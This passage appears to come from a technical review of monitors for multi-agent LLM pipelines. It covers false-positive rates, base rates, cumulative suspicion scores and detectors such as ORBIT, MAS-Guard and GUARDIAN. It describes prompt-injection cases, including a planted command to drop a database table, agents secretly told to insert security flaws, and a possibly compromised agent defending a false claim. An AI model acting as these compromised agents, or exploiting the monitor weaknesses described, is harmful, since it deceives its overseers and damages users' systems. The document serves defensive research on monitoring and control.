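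The executor could also send the researcher the relevant passage from the official release notes. An honest researcher might withdraw the claim, but so might a compromised one, to avoid suspicion. Refusing to withdraw it isn't clear evidence of intent either. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines to go out when it only wants to play in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, that suggests a learned habit rather than an attempt to influence what the owner believes. A model may likewise keep defending a false claim out of habit.

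Xie and colleagues' detector, AgentXposed, combines follow-up questions with a record of each agent's behaviour. A judge model scores each agent from 1 to 10 on six personality traits, including honesty and humility, based on its role and early messages, and updates the scores as the conversation continues. If an agent's scores move by more than one point on average, the system questions the agent and adapts its questions to the previous answers, a method borrowed from police interrogation. The final verdict depends on how far the scores have moved.

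Xie and colleagues tested AgentXposed on four kinds of agent that hid their intentions, in three team structures. It detected 56% to 78% of these agents with a precision of 75% to 84%, so between one in six and one in four of the agents it flagged were honest. They don't report what share of all honest agents it flagged.

AgentXposed did better on agents that openly inserted fabricated facts, with an F1 above 0.89 in centralised teams. But an honest agent that hallucinates also states fabricated facts confidently. Xie and colleagues don't report a comparison with honest agents making similar claims, so it isn't clear whether the system detected malicious intent or only false statements.

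Checking the source gives the clearest evidence in the database example. The operator can compare the researcher's claim with the copy of the notes that the researcher read, then compare that copy with the publisher's official version.

| Result of the check | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The researcher's copy doesn't support the claim | The researcher misread it or is lying |
| The researcher's copy supports the claim, but the official version doesn't | Somebody altered the copy, or it is out of date |
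| Both support the claim | The claim is true, or the publisher is wrong or compromised |

If the copy doesn't support the claim, running the researcher again may help. Smith and colleagues recommend placing a model in closely related situations and observing how its behaviour changes. The operator could give the researcher the official notes several times, with and without the other material it had read. A claim that appears only occasionally is probably a misreading, while one that appears whenever a particular web page is present probably comes from that page. However, changing the context can also change what a model believes, so, as Smith and colleagues point out, a model can give contradictory answers in two contexts and be honest in both.

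The executor doesn't have to wait for the result. Once the official notes contradict the claim, it can keep the signature check in place, whether the researcher made a mistake or was misled.

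## How errors per message add up over a run

The people who run a pipeline see which messages were flagged and how many runs finished, rather than a false-positive rate. The share of flags that are correct depends on how rare attacks are, and the share of runs with a false flag depends on how many messages a run contains.

### Precision when attacks are rare

Let q be the base rate and, as before, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, all per message. Out of N messages, qN are malicious, and the classifier flags qDN of them. The other (1 − q)N are benign, and it flags (1 − q)FN of those. Precision is the first number of flags divided by the total, and N cancels out:

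precision = qD / [qD + (1 − q)F]

On Gosmar and Dahl's synthetic messages, Gemma detected 83.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged 11.4% of legitimate messages. If 1 message in 100 is malicious, 10,000 messages include 100 attacks and 9,900 legitimate messages. At those rates, Gemma would catch about 84 of the attacks and flag about 1,129 legitimate messages, so only 6.9% of its flags would be correct. If 1 message in 1,000 is malicious, about 0.7% of its flags would be correct.

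At a base rate of 1%, detecting every attack would raise Gemma's precision only from 6.9% to 8.1%, while halving its false-positive rate would raise it to 12.9%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about computer intrusion detection systems and concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in their performance. For half of Gemma's flags to be correct, its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.85% at a base rate of 1 in 100, and about 0.08% at 1 in 1,000.

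Detectors that score very well on a balanced test have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) includes a prompt-injection detector that ranks attacks above benign inputs almost perfectly. Its precision falls from 89.3% when one input in ten is an injection to 7.0% when one in 1,000 is. *StepShield* reports a precision of about 60% for its language-model judge at a base rate of 8.1%. At a base rate of 1%, the same judge's precision would be about 15%.

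Precision also depends on how difficult the benign items are to classify. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that, at a base rate of 2%, raises 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Its precision would be 11.7% if all the negatives were ordinary benign runs, but 3.9% if they all came from a harder set.

An operator who knows how often attackers target the pipeline must convert that rate into a base rate per message. If attackers target 1 run in 100, and an attacked run has one malicious message among 20, then 1 message in 2,000 is malicious. At that base rate, Gemma's precision would be about 0.4%.

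### The chance of a false flag in a run

Suppose a run has n benign messages and the classifier's errors are independent of one another. It passes each message with probability 1 − F, so it passes all of them with probability (1 − F)^n. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore:

1 − (1 − F)^n

| False-positive rate per item | 5 items | 20 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% (Gemma, messages) | 45% | 91% | over 99.9% |
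| 2.2% (Qwen3, messages) | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| 0.4% (Anthropic's full classifier, actions) | 2% | 8% | 33% |

To keep the chance of at least one false positive at 5% over a run of 20 messages, the false-positive rate per message has to be 1 − 0.95^(1/20), or about 0.26%. Over 100 messages, it has to be about 0.05%.

Anthropic reduces its false positive rate to 0.4% by using two stages. A fast filter, set to favor blocking, flags 8.5% of benign actions. The same model then reasons about each flagged action before deciding whether to block it. Over 20 independent benign actions, the filter alone would raise at least one false flag in 83% of runs, compared with 8% for the two stages together. The second stage also clears some dangerous actions. In Anthropic's test on 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

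### When errors cluster

Errors in a real pipeline are not independent. Some runs are full of messages that look like attacks, and others have none.

The average number of false flags is n × F whether or not errors cluster, or about 2.3 for Gemma in a run of 20 benign messages. Clustering puts those flags into fewer runs, so the formula overstates how many runs are affected. In the extreme case, where Gemma flags either every message in a run or none, 11.4% of runs would have a false flag instead of 91%. If errors were spread more evenly than chance, the share of affected runs would rise, up to a limit of n × F. For Qwen3 over 20 messages, that limit is 44%, compared with 36% under independence.

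Gemma falsely flags 46% of benign messages with attack-like wording and 7.6% of other benign messages. For a more realistic example, suppose one run in ten contains only messages with attack-like wording, perhaps because the agents are discussing a security report, and the other runs contain none. The average rate is still 11.4%, but 81% of runs now have at least one false flag. The runs with attack-like wording average about nine false flags each, and the others average 1.5.

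The effect was larger in *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026). In Shavit's system, a language model writes a plan from the user's request, listing the tools the task should need, and ordinary code flags any call that departs from it. In one set of results, the system flagged 26.5% of benign calls and 40.8% of benign tasks. The tasks averaged about 3.6 calls, so independent errors would have affected about 67% of them. Differences in task length may explain some of the gap, but errors would be expected to cluster here because the system flags every call to a tool that the plan omits.

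Two detectors can also make the same mistakes. Gosmar and Dahl found 23 benign messages that both Gemma and the text patterns flagged, but only about six would be expected if their false positives were independent. If a rule requires both detectors to flag a message, multiplying their false-positive rates would therefore give only about a quarter of the rule's actual false-positive rate.

A developer who measures false alarms per run doesn't have to estimate the clustering. *DreamGuard* (2026) counts a safe run as a false positive if any step in it triggers an intervention. *E-valuator* (2025) uses the same unit to set the threshold. It takes a sample of runs that should raise no alarm, records the highest score in each, and picks a threshold that few of those maximums exceed. With 200 such runs and a target of 5%, a simple version would set the threshold at the 11th-highest maximum and flag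 only scores above it, which would affect ten runs. *E-valuator* sets it somewhat higher to allow for chance variation in the sample. The method needs no assumption about how errors within a run are related, but the sampled runs have to resemble the pipeline's later runs.

### After a false flag

Suppose the classifier wrongly flags message 1, the planner's genuine request to export the customer table and drop the staging copy. The harm depends on the response to the flag.

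| Response | Effect on the request | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the message | The executor never receives it | Resend a saved copy, if somebody notices |
| Refuse and give a reason | The planner rewords it or finds another way | Nothing to undo, but the retry takes time |
| Roll back a change | The system reverses work already done | Reapply the change, if there is a record of it |
| Ask a person | The request waits | The person approves it |
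| Terminate the agent | The run stops partway | Restart, from a saved state if there is one |

Blocking a command is usually easier to reverse than carrying it out, since a pipeline can drop a table later but may not be able to restore one. However, if an agent has taken a service offline for maintenance and the classifier deletes its message to restart the service, the service stays down, and nobody can undo the hours of lost business.

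Silent deletion is risky because the sender has no reason to try again. The planner may assume that the executor has exported the table and tell the user that it has.

A false flag may disrupt a run very little if the agent learns of the refusal. Claude Code returns each denial to the agent with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach and not try to get around the block. Anthropic says a false positive then leads to a single retry. Hagag and colleagues report that agents in ORBIT also recovered from false blocks by retrying.

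Retrying doesn't always work. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) compares five sets of security rules. In 18 of 26 runs, some of them under attack, the agent completed its task harmlessly after a refusal. Under the strictest rules, once an agent in a benign run had read sensitive data, the system refused every network request and shell command that the agent attempted, including retries. Two of those runs reached the ten-step limit.

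Resending a flagged message unchanged is the least useful kind of retry. Gemma's scores were the same on a second run, so it would flag an identical copy of message 1 every time. Claude Code refers the decision to a person after three denials in a row or 20 in a session, but if the agent is running without a user interface, the system terminates the process. An agent that only resends the same message could therefore lose the whole run because of one false positive.

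Human review is a limited safeguard. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task with ordinary permission prompts and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and not on their own projects. But at a precision of 6.9%, a reviewer would see more than 13 false alarms for every real attack, and the decline over a session suggests that this would make the reviewer less attentive.

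A second model can recheck a flagged call before the system blocks it. In Shavit's test, a reasoning model reviewed the flagged calls using the user's request, the plan and the earlier calls. It cleared 23 of 73 benign calls and only 1 of 238 malicious ones, taking a median of 3.6 seconds per call. The share of benign tasks with at least one flagged call fell from 40.8% to 34.2%.

When an agent can't work around a false block, it leaves the task unfinished. Shavit recalculated results for a prompt-injection classifier on 76 AgentDojo tasks, with an older GPT-4o model as the agent. The classifier cut successful attacks from 45.7% to 7.9%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 67.1% to 42.1%. With another defence, in which a model chose the necessary tools before the agent started, 6.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 69.7% of tasks. It is therefore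 possible to stop most attacks without losing a large share of legitimate work.

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) found that the completion rate for safe tasks closely tracked the false-positive rate, falling as false positives rose. One guardrail, which checked the agent's plans, wrongly flagged 26.76% of safe instructions. With it, the agent completed 45.15% of its tasks, compared with 61.87% without a guardrail. Giving the guardrail an image of what the agent saw reduced false positives to 18.12% and raised completion to 50.67%, but also let more attacks through.

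### When the suspicious text is the evidence

Deleting text can ruin a task even when the flag is correct. *StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) studied agents that help security teams investigate attacks. One of the agents' tasks is to list indicators of compromise, such as the web domains, addresses and file fingerprints that an attacker has used. An attacker can plant instructions in the same logs and tickets that contain these indicators.

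Dai and Guerra-Manzanares built a broad filter that removes lines with instruction-like phrases, including phrases hidden by encoding, and gives the model the rest as structured facts. They also built a selective route for extracting indicators. Before any filtering, it copies everything that looks like a domain, address or fingerprint from the original evidence and records where it came from. The model receives this list with the filtered facts. They tested each model on 64 cases containing planted instructions.

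| Model | No defence | Broad filter | Selective route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.44% | 57.81% | 98.44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 60.94% | 40.62% | 90.63% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 92.19% | 39.06% | 95.31% |
| Qwen3-32B | 98.44% | 46.88% | 96.88% |

The figures are the share of cases in which the model recovered nearly all the indicators. Every model did worse with the broad filter than with no defence, because the filter removed evidence that the task needed. The selective route kept that evidence and greatly improved Gemini's results. Claude did just as well with no defence, so for Claude the selective route only avoided the harm done by the broad filter.

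The same filter suits other tasks, such as summarising an incident, where it raised Claude's success rate from 76.56% to 93.75% because a summary can leave out the attacker's exact words. A workflow that combined extraction with judging severity and recommending a response succeeded 57.81% of the time without a defence, 46.88% with the broad filter and 89.06% when each task had its own route.

These filters use fixed patterns and don't classify whole messages, so the results aren't false-positive rates, but they are relevant to how a pipeline should handle a flag. If a researcher's message quotes an attack that the planner needs to know about, the system could mark the quotation as untrusted and deliver it, much as Claude Code attaches a warning to a sub-agent's flagged results. The StateFence routes also required people to specify in advance what each task needs, and the patterns can miss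 an indicator written in an unfamiliar form.

### Accepting more false positives

A high false-positive rate can be a reasonable choice if each error does little harm. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied personal assistants that keep files of preferences and instructions between conversations. Ordinary chats can gradually loosen the instructions in these files. For example, after a user approves one action, the assistant may record a general rule not to ask for confirmation.

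Their defence, StateGuard, inspects the changes to these files after each interaction and rolls back those that look risky. Depending on the assistant's model and StateGuard's settings, it wrongly rolled back 48% to 61% of harmless changes and missed 4% to 17% of risky ones. A filter that looked for statistically unusual text wrongly rejected at most 9% of harmless changes but missed at least 90% of risky ones.

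Xu and colleagues consider StateGuard's false positives acceptable because they only undo harmless updates, whereas a miss leaves a risky default in place for later conversations. In its best configuration, StateGuard reduced their measure of harm from 4.35–6.42 to 0.03–0.14 and cost less than half a cent per run.

The argument is sound but incomplete. An assistant that forgets half of what it should remember is worse, and the error rates don't measure how much worse. Xu and colleagues suggest holding back a suspicious change and asking the user to confirm it. This would preserve the useful updates, but users would have to confirm about half of all harmless changes, and Anthropic's testers became less careful as they saw more prompts.

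If each flag deleted a message, the same false-positive rate in the database pipeline would remove half of the planner's legitimate commands, and the planner could hardly finish anything.

### Setting the threshold by cost

An operator can put these considerations into one sum. If M is the cost of a missed attack and C the cost of a false flag, the expected cost per message is:

q(1 − D)M + (1 − q)FC

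Suppose 1% of messages are malicious, a missed attack costs $1,000, and a correct flag stops the attack at no cost. All prices here are invented. For 1,000 messages, Gemma would on average miss 1.6 attacks and raise 113 false flags, while Qwen3 at its default thresholds would miss 5.7 attacks and raise 22 false flags.

| Cost of one false flag | Gemma | Qwen3 | No screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (a retry) | $1,631 | $5,662 | $10,000 |
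| $5 (a person's review) | $2,184 | $5,769 | $10,000 |
| $50 (a short run lost) | $7,263 | $6,749 | $10,000 |
| $250 (a long run lost) | $29,835 | $11,105 | $10,000 |

Gemma is the better choice when false flags are cheap, but Qwen3 is better when each one costs $50. At $250 per false flag, the operator would save money by not screening at all. Gemma is worth its extra false flags if a missed attack costs more than about 23 times as much as a false flag, or about 230 times as much when 1 message in 1,000 is malicious.

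The table counts every false flag as a separate loss. If the first one ends the run, later ones in the same run do no further harm, so the figures in the bottom rows are too high, especially if errors cluster.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single classifier if its scores are true probabilities. If a message has probability s of being malicious, flagging it costs (1 − s)C on average and passing it costs sM, so flagging is cheaper when s is above C / (C + M). If a missed attack costs $1,000, the threshold should be about 0.5% when a false flag costs $5 and 20% when it costs $250. ORBIT's default of 0.5 would be right only if the two errors cost the same. Since scores often aren't true probabilities, an operator would do better to measure both error rates at several thresholds on the pipeline's own messages and compare the total costs.

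The consequences of an error differ from message to message, so a single threshold is unlikely to be best for the whole pipeline. A request to drop a table should get a stricter check than a request to read one. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) points out that checking only high-value decisions can also raise the base rate among the items checked, which improves precision.

Shavit tested a version of this idea by exempting calls that only read the user's own data, such as calendar lookups. The share of benign tasks with a blocked call fell from 31.1% to 23.2%, while the share of attacks that got through at the harmful step stayed at 2.0%. Also exempting web-page requests let 5.8% of attacks through at that step, because an agent can send out stolen data in the address of the page it requests.

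## How a stateful auditor works

A stateful auditor needs a rule for updating its record of earlier messages, a way of choosing what to show the judge, and a rule for combining verdicts. Each of these can prevent false positives or cause new ones.

### From message to verdict

Auditors differ in what they store and how much of it the judge sees. In ORBIT, Hagag and colleagues add every message to the agent's log, whatever the verdict. The log doesn't include earlier verdicts, so a wrong flag doesn't count against the agent later. Zhang and colleagues show their judge only the agent's most recent records and truncate ordinary tool output, but they always include the task description, even late in a long run.

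An auditor may have to combine several checks on one message, or verdicts on many messages from one agent. If any single flag is enough for it to decide against the agent, one false positive will cause that decision.

### Four kinds of record

A record can contain the messages, the declared task and role of each agent, the origin of each piece of content, or a running suspicion score. The table shows what an auditor might infer from each kind of record about the three messages to the database executor.

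| Record | Message 1, the user's request | Message 2, the planted command | Message 3, the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message log | Pass, if the log includes the user's request | Flag, if the log includes the user's request | Correct, if the log includes the release notes |
| Declared task and role | Pass, if the task covers both steps | Flag, if the record covers this run's task as well as the planner's role | Pass, because reporting on updates is the researcher's job |
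| Origin of content | Pass, because it came from the user | Flag, because it came from a web page | Compare with the release notes |
| Suspicion score | Depends on the planner's past | Same as for message 1 | Depends on the researcher's past |

The judge can use a log of the whole pipeline to tell the two commands apart, if it can find the relevant entry. A log of only the planner's messages isn't enough.

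A role is quicker to check than a long log, but the planner's role includes ordering exports and deletions, so both commands fit it. The auditor can distinguish them by whether they belong to the task for this run, or by an origin label if it stays attached when the planner rewords the sentence. For the false claim, the auditor can use the label to find the document to consult, but the label doesn't show that the researcher misread it.

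A suspicion score can't distinguish the two commands, because the planner sends both in good faith and its history is the same for both. The score is better suited to an agent that misbehaves repeatedly than to an honest agent that relays one bad sentence.

### Charters and origins in practice

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which developers write a charter for each agent. The charter sets out the agent's role, the kinds of message it may accept and send, the topics and content it must avoid, and its capabilities. A separate configuration lists which agents may contact which others. Ordinary code checks routes, formats and capabilities, while a language model checks whether a message's content fits the charter.

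In one test, a quiz task for one student led to a request for access to every student's individual records. The content check blocked the request, although its route and format were acceptable.

A check can allow a message, return feedback to the agent, ask a person for approval or block the message. The strictest result applies, so one mistaken check can hold up legitimate work.

Across six benchmarks, with agents running on GPT-5.6-Terra, MAS-Guard cut the attack success rate from 27.1% to 4.8%. Performance on benign tasks stayed within the range Kachuee and colleagues had set from the unguarded agents' results. Charters account for only a small part of the reduction. Checks inside individual agents, on things like tool calls and their results, lowered the rate to 7.8% by themselves, and adding the charters' content checks lowered it to 5.1%. The fixed checks on routes, formats and capabilities,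 used alone, lowered it only to 26.4%.

Charters helped more against attacks that spread from agent to agent. On ACIArena, a benchmark of such attacks, adding the content checks to the checks inside agents reduced the success rate from 23.8% to 12.0%.

Kachuee and colleagues measure completed work rather than false positives, so their results may miss some false blocks from which the agent recovered. They also had a language model write the charters from each benchmark's documentation and sample tasks. An operator with less predictable work might find it harder to write suitable charters, and the researchers warn that overly strict policies can suppress legitimate tasks. In the database pipeline, a charter that forbade the planner to order deletions would stop both the planted command and the user's request.

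Another defence in the tests, FIDES, is based on the origin of content. It keeps untrusted text out of the planning agent's context and gives the agent references to that text instead. Only 1.2% of the ACIArena attacks succeeded against FIDES, but its overall performance on benign tasks fell below the acceptable range.

### Adding up weak evidence

A running suspicion score can combine flags that mean little individually. Suppose a classifier flags 10% of an honest agent's messages and 30% of a compromised agent's. Assume for now that flags on different messages are independent for each type of agent. The auditor could accuse an agent after a single flag in 10 messages, or wait for more flags.

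| Flags needed in 10 messages | Compromised agents caught | Honest agents accused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 97.2% | 65.1% |
| 2 or more | 85.1% | 26.4% |
| 3 or more | 61.7% | 7.0% |
| 4 or more | 35.0% | 1.3% |

Requiring three flags instead of one cuts false accusations by almost 90% but misses more than a third of the compromised agents. Both rates improve when the auditor sees more messages. Over 30 messages, an auditor that requires at least six flags catches 92.3% of compromised agents and accuses 7.3% of honest ones.

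The number of flags required has to grow with the length of the run, because after 100 messages an honest agent would have a 99.8% chance of at least three flags. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), which proposes a scoring formula for multi-turn attacks, recommends adding up evidence rather than averaging it, so that repeated small signals count. But if the total never falls, false positives will eventually push an honest agent over any fixed threshold. *FinHarness* (2026), a safety system for finance agents, lets old risk decay and uses the last five scores to decide how closely to check a step.

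Counting flags also ignores the messages that passed. A log-likelihood ratio uses both. If x is the result for one message, either a flag or a pass, its score is:

s(x) = log [P(x | compromised) / P(x | honest)]

With natural logarithms, a flag scores log(0.3/0.1), or about +1.10, and a pass scores log(0.7/0.9), or about −0.25. If the results are independent, the auditor can add the scores. Three flags and seven passes total about +1.54, so this result is about 4.6 times as likely from a compromised agent as from an honest one. If 1 agent in 100 is compromised, the probability that this one is compromised is still only about 4.5%.

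The auditor doesn't have to fix the number of messages in advance. *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) describes a sequential probability ratio test, in which the auditor keeps observing until the likelihood ratio reaches an upper or lower limit. For a target of 5% false accusations and 10% misses, the usual limits on the summed scores are about +2.89 and −2.25. The auditor would then accuse an agent after three flags in a row and clear it after nine passes in a row.

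But an attacker might take over an agent after the test has cleared it. Continuing to add scores doesn't solve this problem, because good behaviour builds up credit. After 40 passes, the total would be about −10.1, and it would take 12 flags in a row to reach +2.89. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, prevents this by never letting the total fall below zero:

G(t) = max[0, G(t − 1) + s(x at message t)]

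The auditor raises an alarm when G reaches a threshold. After the same 40 passes, three flags in a row would be enough to reach 2.89.

An honest agent will also cross any threshold if it runs for long enough. If the assumed rates are right and the flags are independent, a threshold of log(1,000), about 6.9, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 messages before a false alarm, but it also makes detection slower. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an upper bound on the average delay for a test that adds log-likelihood ratios. The bound is the sum of the threshold and the largest possible single step, divided by the average gain per message. Here it is (6.91 + 1.10) / 0.154, or about 52 messages, and the zero floor can only shorten the delay. A run of 20 messages could easily finish before the alarm.

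*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a cumulative sum on conversations in which a user gradually steers a model toward harmful answers. Its detector reads the model's internal activations and adds up how far each turn's risk exceeds the benign average. The cumulative sum lowered the false-positive rate from 13.8% to 7.9%, but it also lowered the detection rate from 93.8% to 88.7% and delayed the average alarm from 1.49 to 1.11 turns before the model complied.

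### When several flags are one mistake

Adding scores works only if each flag is new evidence. Suppose the researcher repeats its false claim about the signature check in five messages, and the classifier flags all five. If the auditor treated the flags as independent, it would calculate that they were 3⁵, or 243, times as likely from a compromised agent as from an uncompromised one. It would then raise its estimate of the chance of compromise from 1% to 71%.

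But an honest researcher may be repeating its first mistake, and a classifier that flagged the claim once will probably flag it again. If a compromised researcher would have repeated the claim just as often, the four repeats add no evidence of compromise. The correct likelihood ratio is then 3, which raises the probability of compromise from 1% to only about 2.9%. The auditor may also come to suspect an honest planner or executor that gets flagged for quoting the claim.

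Requiring more flags before accusing an agent doesn't help if the classifier's errors cluster completely. If it flags all 10 messages from 10% of honest agents and none from the rest, the auditor would accuse that same 10% whether it required one flag, all 10, or any number in between.

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses a sequential test to decide when debating agents have reached agreement. It assumes that scores from different rounds are independent, but acknowledges that in real debates they are not. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests testing instead for a change in what the monitor would expect given the past. In the database pipeline, the auditor could group messages that make the same claim and count each group once. It would then have to recognise reworded copies without mistaking a new false claim for an old one.

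### Measuring a whole session

An auditor can also look for changes that no single message shows. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, use the term Conversational Risk Accumulation for conversations in which acceptable turns add up to something harmful. Their framework updates three signals after every turn:

- Semantic drift measures how far the conversation has moved from the user's stated purpose. It compares numerical representations of their meaning.
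- Information accumulation tracks what the assistant has disclosed about each person, organisation or place. Sensitive details count for more, and the score rises faster as a profile nears completion.
- The compliance gradient measures whether the assistant's refusals have become less frequent over the last few turns.

The simplest version combines the signals with fixed weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. Mishra and colleagues also trained a small neural network, CRA-Net, on the sequence of signals and other features, such as message length. A variant called CRA-Net DA learns to ignore differences between attack types, so it relies less on clues specific to one type.

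They tested these detectors on 240 synthetic conversations of eight user turns each. Half were benign but covered topics similar to those in the attacks. They set each detector's threshold to catch 90% of attacks in a separate set. The fixed-weight score flagged 66.7% of the benign conversations, CRA-Net flagged 0.8%, and CRA-Net DA flagged 29.2%.

The fixed weights failed in particular on attacks in which a user gathers information about a person piece by piece. The matching benign conversations were about famous people such as Marie Curie and contained many names and places. These conversations often received higher risk scores than the attacks, which involved fictional people and fewer recognisable names.

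The false-positive rate also depended on how the researchers set the threshold. On a later version of the benchmark, they set CRA-Net DA's threshold so that it flagged at most 1% of 1,000 ordinary conversations, and the model caught every attack in the test set. Those conversations were probably easier to recognize as benign than ones written to match the attacks.

GPT-4o-mini made no errors on the original test when it read each whole transcript, so the text alone was enough for that test. Mishra and colleagues reject this approach for routine use because of its cost, delay and privacy risks. The test conversations were between users and assistants, whereas agents in a pipeline normally move from the opening request to narrower subtasks, and may refuse one another too rarely for a trend in refusals to be informative.

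*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) monitors messages between agents. It represents a discussion as a graph, with a node for each agent in each round and a link wherever one agent's reply reaches another in the next round. A neural network learns to reconstruct the replies and links from a compressed version, using earlier rounds as well as the current one. Agents whose replies or links it reconstructs badly get high anomaly scores. The system removes the agent with the highest score and continues the discussion without it.

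GUARDIAN looks for hallucinations and planted errors in the same way. In one maths problem, it removed a malicious agent after the first round, then removed an honest agent after the second round because it had hallucinated. The two remaining agents agreed on the right answer. Removing the honest agent helped the group, but it would count as a false positive if the detector were meant to find compromised agents.

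Between 8.3% and 30.7% of GUARDIAN's removals were mistakes, depending on the dataset and type of error. These are shares of the removals, not false-positive rates. Zhou and colleagues argue that a mistaken removal does little damage because the other agents can do the same work. As with BlindGuard, this argument holds only for groups whose agents have the same role.

The results for history are mixed. On maths problems with GPT-3.5-turbo agents prone to hallucination, GUARDIAN usually did better than a version that saw only the current round when the group was small, but worse when it was large:

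| Number of agents | Accuracy with history | Accuracy with current round only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55.1% | 50.2% |
| 4 | 56.2% | 49.3% |
| 5 | 51.2% | 51.3% |
| 6 | 47.2% | 51.6% |
| 7 | 45.5% | 53.2% |

Zhou and colleagues don't explain the reversal. A larger graph may give the network more irrelevant variation to learn from. The figures measure accuracy, so we can't tell from them whether the network removed more honest agents.

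### False alarms from the record

*Agent Control Protocol* (Fernandez, 2026) describes software that scores an agent's requests to use tools. Each request gets points for the action and the resource, plus penalties based on the agent's history, so old activity can make a new request look suspicious. The software doesn't read message text. It approves scores up to 39, refers scores from 40 to 69 to a person, and denies anything higher.

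In one experiment, an agent made 11 harmless requests to read public data and then requested a financial transfer involving a sensitive resource. The transfer would normally score 50 and go to a person, but the earlier reads triggered a 20-point penalty for too many requests, so the system denied the transfer. Fernandez fixed this by counting requests separately for each combination of agent, action and resource, which returned the transfer's score to 50.

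Legitimate repetition is harder to handle, because it involves the same action and resource each time. In another experiment, an agent made 500 identical transfer requests, each acceptable by itself. The system approved 2, referred 8 and refused 490. Fernandez presents this as a successful defence against abuse, but a payroll agent paying 500 people from one account could produce a similar pattern. The behavioural check that Gosmar and Dahl tested had the same problem with repeated questions, because it didn't read the content. It also missed all 10 attacks that switched between senders.

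Shortening a long history can also remove the fact that would clear a message. If the judge sees only the last 50 messages, it misses an approval given 60 messages earlier, and the authorised action looks unauthorised. Trimming a tool's output could cut the passage of the release notes that supports a researcher's claim. Keeping everything avoids these gaps but gives the judge more irrelevant text to search. But more text isn't always harmful, as Chen and colleagues found with longer sequences of tool calls.

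Fernandez responds to the concern about old suspicion by reporting a false-denial rate of 0.00, based on two small tests. One scored 20 sample requests under five threshold settings, and no request approved under the default settings was denied under any other. Fernandez calls this test a stateless baseline, so it doesn't show what happens after suspicion has built up.

The other test followed one agent with four tools. After an attack had caused several denials, the agent made 10 normal requests. That history added 15 points to each request's score. Four weather queries (score 15) and three profile lookups (score 30) still passed. The system denied a transfer, which it would have denied anyway. It also denied two system audits, whose score had risen from 60 to 75 and which would have gone to a person for approval before the attack.

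Fernandez doesn't count the audits as false denials, because the audits use a privileged tool and the tighter control after an attack is intentional. If the audits were legitimate, though, the agent's history turned two requests for approval into refusals. After three denials within 10 minutes, the system refuses all of an agent's requests for five minutes, including harmless ones. The test began an hour after the attack, when that period was already over.

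## Single-turn and stateful screening compared

The ORBIT experiments by Hagag and colleagues are the most direct comparison, because the main difference between the stateful auditor and the single-turn screen is that the auditor has a log of the monitored agent's earlier messages. If the log helps, the auditor should stop more attacks than the screen or block legitimate work less often.

### The same judge with and without a log

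In the main experiment, several GPT-5.4 agents worked at the same time on one software repository, each fixing a different reported problem. In the attacked runs, one agent also had secret instructions to add a security flaw. Hagag and colleagues ran 50 tasks under each condition. With no screening, the attack succeeded in 72% of runs.

| Threshold | Attack success, single-turn | False blocks, single-turn | Attack success, stateful | False blocks, stateful |
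|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 27 | 12% | 31 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 10 | 24% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 30% | 3 | 32% | 4 |

The false blocks are totals over 50 benign tasks. At the default threshold of 0.5, both screens cut successful attacks to 6 of 50 runs, and the auditor made slightly more false blocks than the single-turn screen. At 0.8, the auditor made half as many false blocks as the single-turn screen but let two more attacks succeed. At 0.9, the two screens had almost the same results.

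Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a useful difference. The 95% confidence interval for 6 successes in 50 runs is 5.6% to 23.8%. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, the true gap between the screens at 0.5 could be up to about 13 percentage points in either direction. Both screens ran on the same 50 tasks, so a paired comparison might narrow this range, but Hagag and colleagues pair each screen only with the undefended runs.

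The gap in false blocks at 0.8 is also weak evidence. If a false block were equally likely to come from either screen, 15 of them would split 10 to 5 or more unevenly about 30% of the time. Such splits are even more likely when false blocks cluster in the same tasks. At 0.5, the single-turn screen's 27 false blocks fell in only 14 tasks, compared with about 21 expected if they had fallen at random. Hagag and colleagues don't report how many tasks the auditor's 31 false blocks affected.

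The agents recovered from these errors by retrying, and every benign run finished at every threshold. The agents resolved 55.5% of the problems with no defence, 52.0% with the single-turn screen at a threshold of 0.5, and 57.5% with the auditor. The confidence interval for the single-turn screen's effect runs from a loss of 9 percentage points to a gain of 2, so the experiment doesn't rule out that false blocks reduced the share of problems resolved.

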